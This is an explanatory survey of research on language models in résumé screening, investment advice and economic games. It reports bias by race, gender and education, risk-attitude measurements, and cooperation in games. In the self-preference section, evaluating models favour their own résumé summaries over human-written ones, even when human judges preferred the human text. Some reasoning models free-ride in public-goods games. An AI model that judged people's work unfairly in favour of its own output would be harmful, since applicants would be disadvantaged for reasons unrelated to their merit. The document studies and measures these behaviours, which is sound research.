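Some screening software compares texts with an embedding model instead of asking a chatbot for a verdict. The model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited such systems in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. According to Rozado's summary, the systems favoured White-associated names and disadvantaged Black men, and the length of the résumé and how common the name was also affected the ranking.

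This contrasts with the results for recent chatbots, but the two kinds of system do different jobs. An embedding model measures how similar texts are and does not follow an instruction to judge a candidate fairly. Some employers may use both, for example by having an embedding model choose 50 résumés for a chatbot to assess. They cannot rely on an audit of the chatbot alone, because candidates removed by the embedding model never reach the chatbot.

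The wording of a job advertisement can also change how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports experiments with versions of Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Advertisements in "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness and independence, lowered the scores of female candidates. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at the exclusion of some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more. The effect was 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison points the same way.

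These effects came mainly from explicit labels for the candidates' race or gender. Most other audits use only names, so the results may not carry over to ordinary résumés. The models Rozado tested favoured women more when the CVs stated their gender, so labels do not always hurt women. The two experiments may have found opposite effects because they used different models and advertisements.

### Other countries and harder tests

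Most hiring audits use American names and jobs. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' leaning towards women extends to Japan, where women hold about 11 per cent of managerial positions. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and wrote all the prompts in Japanese. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names.

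Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average. Measured in standard deviations of the score differences within pairs, the effect was largest for GPT-4o (0.38), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.34), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.31) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.15). The effect for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.07, which could be chance. Women even scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. The models did not simply reproduce the preferences of Japanese employers, at least for résumés like these, which Claude had converted from American originals.

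*Minimal But Conditional* (July 2026) audited three current models and tried to provoke bias. It first confirmed that the models could tell strong candidates from weak ones, because a model that ignored the résumés would also show no racial gap. It then weakened the candidates, relaxed the instructions and added language about fitting in with a company's culture. Differences by race and gender stayed very small. The models favoured candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that effect came from how the résumés had been built. The only open-weight model of the three also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

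This is more reassuring than a single test with no significant result, but it covers three models and a limited set of prompts. Other experiments have found larger gaps after adding details about the company. According to *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, newer models show less gender and race bias, but their bias related to educational background remains significant. Whether a preference for certain universities is a leaning depends on how well the university predicts job performance, which an audit that only swaps names cannot establish.

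### Do models prefer résumés they wrote themselves?

Applicants now use language models to write résumés, and employers use them to read those résumés. Applicants who use the same model as the employer may have an advantage, unrelated to race or gender, because of self-preference, which is a model's tendency to rate text it wrote above comparable text by people or other models.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 real résumés from a website, written before language models were in wide use. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the remaining text. The evaluating model then saw only two summaries of the same candidate, its own and one by a person, in random order, and chose the stronger. The researchers also set a word range for the new summaries because models often prefer longer texts.

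Xu and colleagues measured self-preference as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary, minus the share that went to the other one. If P is the first share, the bias is

P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1.

A bias of 82 per cent means that the model chooses its own summary 91 per cent of the time, and a bias of zero means that it does so half the time.

Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, because a model could prefer its own summaries simply for being better written. After adjustment, the bias against human-written summaries was still between 67 and 82 per cent for the five larger models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o). It was weaker in smaller models, at 28 per cent for Mistral 7B and 12 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B.

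The researchers also had people compare some of the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the one written by a person. The preference was generally weaker but still present when a model only polished the applicant's existing summary, which is probably closer to how most people use these tools.

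### Their own writing, or any model's writing?

The pattern was weaker and mixed when models compared their own summaries with those of other models. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries by 15.5 per cent over Llama's and by 12 per cent over GPT-4o's. Llama showed little preference for its own summaries, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. When Xu and colleagues used human judgements of quality instead, none of the three models had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

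GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's writing is hard to explain if the bias depends on a model recognising its own style. The large bias against human writing may partly reflect a preference for the polished style that many models share. The experiment did not ask each model to choose between a human summary and one by a different model, which could have separated the two explanations. If models favour any machine-written text, an applicant could use almost any chatbot, but if each model favours its own, the applicant would need to guess which one the employer uses.

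The adjustment for quality is also imperfect because it covers only features that software can measure, and a summary can be clear and persuasive in other ways. The human judgements address this problem more directly, but each comparison had only three judges, who looked at 30 pairs each.

### Simulated shortlists and two remedies

To estimate the effect on who gets an interview, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. Each round included two résumés for each of five candidates, one with the human-written summary and one with a summary written by the evaluating model. The model had to choose four of the ten résumés. With no preference, it would choose two of each kind on average.

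Candidates with the model's own summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. Where it was 60 per cent, these candidates filled an average of about 2.5 of the four shortlist places if that figure is a relative increase, or 3.5 if it is a difference between selection rates, which is how Xu and colleagues measure bias elsewhere.

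The simulation probably overstates the advantage of a machine-written summary in an ordinary applicant pool. It compared each human-written résumé with a machine-written version for the same candidate, so the two differed only in their summaries. Real applicants also differ in experience and skills, which would often outweigh the style of a summary. The advantage would also shrink as more applicants used the same model, since they would no longer stand out.

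Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they told the model not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, and to focus only on the quality of the content. In the second, they added two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and used the majority vote.

| Evaluating model | Original bias | With the instruction | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
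| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction worked well for Llama but left most of the bias in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. With its bias at 61 per cent, GPT-4o would still choose its own summary about four times out of five. Voting reduced the bias by at least 60 per cent in all three models, but two small models that agree can outvote the large one. Small models may have little self-preference because they are worse at telling styles apart, and they may also be worse at telling good summaries from poor ones. Before using such a panel, an employer would need to check that it still picks the stronger candidates.

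## How much risk do models advise, and which investments do they prefer?

An investor has to take a position on risk, whereas an employer can treat two equally qualified candidates alike. Cash is safe but grows slowly, while shares tend to grow faster over long periods but sometimes lose much of their value. Choosing any mix of the two means judging how much uncertainty to accept for a higher return. A risk-averse person prefers a certain sum to a gamble with a higher average payoff.

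### Measuring risk aversion

Economists often measure risk aversion with a formula for the value a person gets from a sum of money x:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r).

The number r measures the person's risk aversion. At r = 0, only the average payoff matters. When r is above 0, each additional pound is worth less to the person than the one before, so they avoid gambles. When r is below 0, they seek gambles out. The formula would divide by zero at r = 1, so economists use the logarithm of x there instead.

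A gamble with an even chance of winning 100 or nothing pays 50 on average. A person with r = 0 values it the same as a certain 50. At r = 0.5, the formula becomes u(x) = 2√x, so the gamble's expected utility is ½ × 2√100 = 10. A certain sum c has the same utility if 2√c = 10, which gives c = 25, so this person would prefer any certain sum above 25 to the gamble.

The formula is called constant relative risk aversion because multiplying every amount by the same number does not change a person's choice. Researchers can therefore compare people who played for different stakes.

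A language model's caution with money may also depend on whether it is choosing for itself, predicting what another person would choose, or advising a client.

### What models choose for themselves

Brokers often use a questionnaire to find out how much risk suits a new customer. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave one from the American broker Charles Schwab to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, 100 times each. The models answered first as an individual investor, then as investors who differed in age, wealth and experience. A higher score means a greater tolerance for risk.

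| Model | No persona | 20s → 50s | Below → above average wealth | No → professional experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 29.9 → 19.9 | 13.2 → 29.6 | 9.6 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 24.1 → 21.1 | 8.1 → 31.0 | 9.0 → 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.7 | 23.3 → 15.2 | 7.1 → 30.8 | 5.2 → 24.1 |

Without a persona, GPT-4o's answers matched the profile of a "moderately aggressive" investor, and the other two models' answers matched a "moderate" one. All three gave long investment horizons. Gemini's answers were the same every time, and GPT-4o's varied the most.

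Wealth moved the scores by 16 to 24 points, far more than the five-point difference between the models' default scores. A model's default profile therefore matters most when it has no information about the investor. The effect of experience is partly built into the questionnaire, which includes questions about investment knowledge and previous investments, so an investor without either will score lower.

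A cautious model may dislike risk or overestimate it, and a questionnaire can't show which. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking for a danger rating from 0 to 100 as well as a decision. Six models and 100 people completed three tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment, and dividing money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. Each model did each task 100 times. The researchers then compared how boldly each model or person acted at the same level of perceived danger.

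Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six models in the drone task and the most cautious in the medical and financial tasks. Its decisions were also less predictable. In medical cases where it perceived similar danger, it made its most common choice only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for Claude.

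Sun and colleagues left Grok out when they reported perfect agreement between the tasks. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for that agreement, even though dropping an exception after seeing the results usually weakens a finding. Five models ranked at random would come out in the same order in all three tasks once in 14,400 (120²) attempts. Allowing for a free choice of which of the six models to drop raises the probability to only about one in 2,400. A model that is cautious with patients is therefore likely to be among the more cautious with money, although the result covers few models.

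The models were all near the middle of the human range. Sun and colleagues suspect that post-training narrowed the models' range, but part of the difference comes from the size of the groups. If risk attitudes follow a bell curve, the most cautious and boldest members of a group of 100 are typically about five standard deviations apart, compared with only about 2.5 in a group of six.

### Predicting how people gamble

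*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and o1-mini could predict the lottery choices of 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. The models received each person's age, gender, education, income and city, then answered the same lottery questions as that person. The table shows the average risk aversion, r, estimated from the real and simulated choices.

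| City | People | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.62 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o overestimated people's risk aversion in all four cities, while o1-mini overestimated it in three and underestimated it in Hong Kong.

One of the Sydney lotteries offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which is 10.25 on average. By the formula, the lottery is worth as much as a certain 7.3 to someone with the average r of the real respondents, 5.6 at o1-mini's estimate and 1.7 at GPT-4o's. The real respondents could have taken 8 for certain instead. Someone with any of these three r values would take the 8, but at GPT-4o's value they would take even 2 over the lottery.

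Prompts in Chinese made the predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing less accurate, even though most of the original answers there were in Chinese. GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95.

An adviser that made the same mistake about clients would recommend too little risk. But the models in this study had to guess people's attitudes from their demographics, while clients can tell an adviser how much risk they will accept. When clients do, models rely heavily on what they say.

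### How closely advice follows the client's answer

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 client profiles in which age, income, savings, investment horizon and other characteristics varied almost independently of one another. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 built a portfolio for each client from 20 products. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the recommendations from the profiles, and calculated what share of the prediction, s, came from each characteristic. Their measure of concentration is

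FC = Σ s²,

which is 1 if a single characteristic determines the advice and close to zero if many contribute equally.

For the share of money in stocks, GPT-4o's concentration was 0.78, about what a single characteristic with an 88 per cent share would produce (0.88² = 0.77). In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. The full GPT-5.4 model spread the weight more evenly.

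Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse and argue that it does not meet the legal standard for suitable advice, which requires an adviser to consider all of a client's circumstances. The shares, like the weights in the economic policy experiment, depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each characteristic. Stated risk tolerance should also count for a lot because it is the client's own wish, though how much depends on how reliable the client's answer is.

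*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked American households the same four-level risk question in 2007 and 2009. Of the people who answered both times, 41 per cent chose a different level in 2009. The researchers gave seven current models the profiles of 800 households twice, changing only the answer to this question, and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks.

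The average change in the recommended share ranged from 10.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 16.3 points for Mistral Large 4. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation explains little of the difference. All seven models, which also included GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, behaved alike.

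Some of these people may really have changed their minds, because a financial crisis struck between the two interviews. The researchers also used a second set of answers, given six months apart with no crisis in between. The advice moved by a similar amount, 11.2 to 17.7 points on average.

To work out how much of this movement is justified, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as the client's true attitude plus random error. Answers from the two interviews had a correlation of 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21 per cent of the variation in the answers. The share of a change in the answer that should carry over to the estimate of the client's attitude is then

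λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

A client who moves up one level on the questionnaire should be treated as only a third of a level more willing to take risk. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it would have under this rule. The calculation assumes that the models' response when told that an answer is very reliable matches how they would adjust a portfolio to a client's true attitude.

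The advice became extreme at the ends of the risk-tolerance scale. When clients rated their willingness to take risks as 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 households, whatever their age, wealth or investment horizon. At a rating of 10, the seven models recommended 48 to 72 percentage points more in stocks than at 0. Judging by what American households actually hold, the stock share for the same 100 households would vary much less, from 26 to 37 per cent across the scale. Real portfolios are a weak standard for good advice, though, since many people rarely adjust them.

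Warning the models that a client's answer was unreliable had the side effect of moving their advice towards a generic middle allocation. They advised clients who were unwilling to take any risk to hold 22 per cent in stocks, instead of 4 per cent without the warning. This may be sensible for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the choice of a client who meant it. Asking the client a single clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, it cut the average swing in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer, and kept the change in advice when the client confirmed it.

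### Advice in response to ordinary questions

The profiles in these audits always included a risk tolerance, which real users may not mention. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing. They sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year of their lives. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

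Almost everyone in the simulation ended up owning stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the model recommended a smaller share in stocks as people aged past 45. Nearly all had more than $10,000 in savings by the age of 30, whereas many of the real respondents had little. The advice combined boldness and caution, steering people into the stock market but away from individual shares and cryptocurrencies, and towards larger reserves. The simulated behaviour was closer to the recommendations of standard economic theory than the respondents' real behaviour was.

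The advice departed from the theory in other ways. It suited unusually patient people, often used round numbers and simple rules, and included sharp spending cuts for people who lost their jobs, even when they had enough savings to avoid such cuts.

GPT-5.2 also recommended a higher share of diversified stock funds to men than to women. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues added a label such as "I am a man" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. The label accounted for about a third of the gap, and only this part counts as a leaning. The other two-thirds came from differences in what men and women had written. Race labels had essentially no effect.

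The consequences build up slowly. In the simulation, wealth at age 60 was about 5 per cent higher with only men's requests than with only women's. This difference reflects both causes.

### Favourite stocks and diversified funds

Earlier models gave less diversified advice. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Copilot how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The models put more than 93 per cent of the stock investments into American companies, compared with 59 per cent for a fund that tracks stock markets worldwide. They also invested more than the fund in technology and in consumer cyclical companies, which sell things like cars and travel. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed similar preferences, and their portfolios were even more concentrated in a few sectors.

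American savers' portfolios are also a reasonable baseline, alongside the world fund. The investors did not say where they lived, but they wrote in English and had dollars to invest, so the models may have assumed they were American. Human investors tend to prefer companies from their own country, so a portfolio that is tilted relative to the world market may be ordinary for an American saver.

Up to 28 per cent of the money went into shares that had been among the most heavily traded in the previous three months, compared with 9 per cent for the fund. Winder and colleagues call this trend chasing, but investors may trade a share heavily while its price is falling, so the measure is clearer evidence of a preference for popular shares than for rising ones. They also found that more than half of the money went into "active" investments, but that category includes bonds and money-market investments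 as well as individual stocks.

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, on 16,200 differently worded requests for stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies, savings products or mixed portfolios. Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models. Recommendations were concentrated on a few products, with an average Gini index of about 0.93. The index is 0 if a model recommends every product equally often and close to 1 if a few products receive nearly all the recommendations.

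That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the index covers only products the model named at least once. A model that recommends ten stocks 100 times each has a Gini index of 0. If it also names 990 other stocks once each, the index rises to 0.49, even though the first ten now receive only half the recommendations. Claude named 2,961 stocks and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 278, so their scores are hard to compare. A fund that follows the whole market would also score high, since a few companies make up much of the market's value.

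These results differ from those for GPT-5.2 partly because of how the requests were worded. Zhi and colleagues told the models which type of product to recommend and allowed no explanation, so a model asked for stocks could not suggest a diversified fund instead. Most people who write their own requests leave that option open. The models tested were also older than GPT-5.2. A preference for Apple may still affect users who ask current models for individual stocks, but it probably affects fewer users than the Gini index suggests.

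### Sectors, company size and strategy

To see which companies a model prefers when the arguments are equal, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, invented evidence about 427 large American companies. For each company, another model wrote equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell, predicting price changes of plus or minus 5 per cent. Six models then chose "buy" or "sell" ten times per company, with the evidence in random order. The preference score for a company is

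π = |buy decisions − sell decisions| / 10.

A score of 1 means the model made the same choice every time. The formula ignores the sign, so the score measures how firm a preference is, not whether the model favors buying. A model that chose by coin flip would average about 0.25, so the lowest realistic score is well above zero.

DeepSeek-V3 made the same choice about 93% of the time for the largest quarter of the companies (a score of 0.86) and about 84% of the time for the smallest (0.67). Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had firmer preferences about larger companies, while the firmness of GPT-4.1's preferences hardly varied with company size. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies, but the score shows only that these models hold firmer views about them, which could include firm views that investors should sell. Firmer views fit the researchers' explanation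 that models have read more about well-known companies.

The models did not share a favourite sector. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini had the firmest preferences about energy companies, DeepSeek about technology and Qwen about utilities. The researchers tested only the gap between each model's highest and lowest sector. With 11 sectors there are 55 possible pairs, so the most extreme one will often look significant by chance. The evidence for a gap is therefore too weak to rely on for DeepSeek (p = 0.014) and Gemini (p = 0.035), but it is more convincing for Llama.

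A separate test measured which of two opposing arguments the models favored. One predicted that a recent price trend would continue (momentum), and the other that it would reverse (the contrarian view). Each view supported buying in half the cases and selling in the other half. All six models sided with the contrarian view more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Qwen had the widest gap, at 68 percentage points, but it was only just significant, which suggests that the test counted few of Qwen's decisions.

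The models' preference for contrarian arguments was hard to change. Even when the opposing evidence predicted a price change of 15 per cent and the supporting evidence only 5 per cent, most models reversed their decision less than 60 per cent of the time. An analyst who took the numbers at face value would always reverse it. Lee and colleagues note that reasoning models might simply compare the numbers, so newer models may do better on this test.

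Other experiments do not show the same contrarian preference. In *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025), twelve models built portfolios, and many of their explanations described giving less weight to weak or financially troubled companies, which is closer to a momentum strategy. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' answers matched analysts' ratings much more often when the text included those ratings. A model's preference for a strategy therefore depends on the task and on the opinions included in the text. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) shows that researchers can also change such preferences by adjusting a single artificial neuron inside the model.

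### An American and a Chinese model on Chinese companies

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) found that ChatGPT 4.1 was more optimistic about Chinese companies than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Both models predicted the share prices and earnings of 4,978 Chinese companies at the end of 2024, about six months after the models' training data ended. Human investors, by contrast, tend to favour companies from their own country.

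ChatGPT's price predictions were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a difference equal to 12.5 per cent of the average share price. Its earnings predictions were also higher, and its predictions of both price and earnings were less accurate than DeepSeek's. For 5,844 American companies, the models did not differ significantly.

The gap seems to come from news that ChatGPT lacked. ChatGPT was most optimistic, relative to DeepSeek, about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media. Its price prediction was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's when a company's bad news appeared only in Chinese sources, and about 0.7 yuan lower when a company's good news appeared only there. ChatGPT therefore did not simply favour Chinese companies, and a user could not know in advance which way its forecast for a given company would lean.

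Cao and colleagues then gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese news about each company. The gap disappeared because ChatGPT's predictions fell and DeepSeek's stayed about the same. Letting the models search the web removed roughly three-quarters of the gap in prices and earnings, and asking in Mandarin removed about a third. The leaning persisted in GPT-5 nano.

The researchers also invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names. The models' predictions for these companies did not differ significantly, which suggests that a Chinese name alone does not make ChatGPT optimistic. But with 100 companies instead of nearly 5,000, this test is about seven times less precise and could miss a modest effect. The experiment with added news is stronger evidence. Because the study used one main model from each country, it can explain the gap between these two models but cannot show that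 American and Chinese models differ in general.

### A leaning, or a lesson from past returns?

A model's preference for large or technology companies may be justified. Many of these companies earned high returns in the years covered by its training data, and the model could have learned something true about their prospects. It could also have learned mostly from articles that praised companies after they had done well, in which case it would recommend past winners without any insight into future returns.

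The balanced arguments in Lee and colleagues' experiment can't settle this. The experiment used the companies' real names, and a sensible analyst would also fall back on prior knowledge of a company when the new evidence cancels out. Returns after the advice are more informative, but one period is not enough. Between July 2023 and January 2025, the portfolios from ChatGPT and Gemini in Winder and colleagues' study performed about as well as the world fund once the researchers adjusted for risk, and Copilot's did worse. Technology shares rose sharply in those months, which helped any portfolio that held a lot of them.

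Cao and colleagues controlled for past returns, size and profitability when they compared the two models' predictions for the same Chinese companies. They also tested the models on invented companies, for which no record exists, and chose a target date late enough that the training data could not include the outcome.

A similar audit of sector preferences could give a model the accounts and past returns of an invented company, and change only whether the company makes software or cement. A preference for software could not then be due to the company's own record, but it could still be due to the software industry's general record, so the prompt would also have to state the same past returns for both industries.

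That would establish whether the preference is a leaning, but not whether it costs investors money. To find that out, auditors need to compare the model's recommendations with a simple alternative. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) uses a fixed, published rule as its benchmark, and reports that dividing the money equally among the assets matched the researchers' more elaborate rule. The comparison would have to cover several periods after the training data ends, because technology shares tend to rise and fall together, and one good or bad year for them would otherwise decide the result.

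## How do models divide money in economic games?

A model's advice to a client negotiating a price or an official dividing a budget affects how much other people get, whereas investment advice mostly affects the person who asks for it. Economic games, in which players divide money, test how models make such choices.

### The games and how people play them

In the dictator game, one player has $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A dictator who gives $30 keeps $70. Someone who cared only about their own money would give nothing, but people give about 28 per cent on average, according to a review of human experiments cited by Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*

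In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder can accept or refuse. If the proposer offers $40 out of $100 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $60 and the responder gets $40. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that people offer around 40 per cent of the money on average and often reject offers below 20 per cent.

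In one version of the trust game, both players start with 12 points. If the sender sends 8, the experimenter triples them to 24, and the receiver holds 36. If the receiver then returns 12, both players gain, with the receiver ending on 24 and the sender on 16, but if the receiver returns nothing, the sender is left with 4. People send about half of what they have and return about 37 per cent of the tripled amount, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

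In the public-goods game, a group earns most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping their own points. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 200. If one keeps their points, the pot doubles from 300 to 600, so the other three get 150 each and the free-rider has 250. People contribute about 38 per cent of their points on average. The prisoner's dilemma is a similar game for two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. People who play it once cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

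### Four models compared with people

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* collected 100 decisions per role from each of four models. As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B gave more than people did, and GPT-4o gave exactly half every time. As ultimatum proposers, only Qwen offered more than people. As responders, GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B would accept less than people would, and GPT-4o was always willing to take $1 out of $100.

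GPT-4o therefore shared equally when it didn't have to, but did not insist on an equal share for itself. Economists describe such preferences with a formula for how much a player values getting x when the other player gets y:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures the dislike of having less than the other player, and β the dislike of having more. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemma had a β of 0.54 and accepted any positive offer. Giving away $1 narrows the gap between the players by $2, which is worth 2 × 0.54 = $1.08 to a player with this β, so such a player keeps giving until the shares are equal. In people, α is usually larger than β, but in Gemma it was smaller. An opponent who knew that a negotiator had Gemma's preferences could exploit them by offering almost nothing.

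The four models also differed markedly from one another. DeepSeek and GPT-4o each gave nearly the same answer every time, while Llama's answers varied almost as much as those of different people. Listing 21 possible amounts, instead of letting the models name any number, significantly changed the results in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role.

Players in the ultimatum game may make generous offers to avoid rejection, so comparing these offers with gifts in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, helps separate strategy from generosity. Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both games with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Five of them, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, generally offered more in the ultimatum game, as people do. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, which is hard to explain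 as a response to the risk of rejection.

### Are models that reason less cooperative?

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four of them with models from the same vendors that answer directly. Each model played each game 100 times. In the public-goods game, players had to contribute everything or nothing.

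| Answers directly → reasons first | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public-goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

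The reasoning models were less generous and less cooperative in every comparison, but the difference was small for Claude. DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its money in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step. Its cooperation in the public-goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent when it reasoned in 15 steps. This is better evidence that reasoning reduced cooperation, but the content of the steps may matter as much as their number. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one published example ends with an instruction to "ensure self-interest".

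Li and Shirado also let the models pay to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly. GPT-4o did so in 98 per cent of trials and o1, a reasoning model, in 59 per cent. The reasoning version of Gemini also punished less often than the non-reasoning version, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more often.

Over ten rounds of the public-goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall.

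How much newer reasoning models cooperate depends on how their partner behaves. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with partners who played generously and 18 per cent of the time with partners who tried to exploit them.

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

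These averages depend partly on the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5 per cent of the time after its opponent defected, so it would have cooperated much less against less cooperative players. In Affonso's study, the smaller models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies, while the largest models faced only fixed strategies. GPT-5 Nano's low average is not due to its opponents, because it almost never cooperated whatever they did.

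In the last round of a ten-round game, the partner can no longer retaliate, so that round shows whether a model cooperates only to keep its partner cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate started at 87 per cent, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and then dropped to zero.

### Roles, hidden instructions and units

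A sentence of instructions can affect play more than switching to another model does. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games in late 2023 and early 2024. Each model played without a role, then as a selfish player and as an unselfish one.

When given no role, all three models sent about half their points in a single-round game, much as people did. As receivers, they returned 23 to 32 per cent of all the points they held, compared with 17 per cent for people. These shares are lower than the usual 37 per cent partly because the total includes the receiver's own starting points. ChatGPT-4 sent 23 per cent when given a selfish role and 73 per cent when given an unselfish one, while Claude sent 20 and 87 per cent. Overall, changing the role had about 2 to 2.5 times the effect of changing the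 model.

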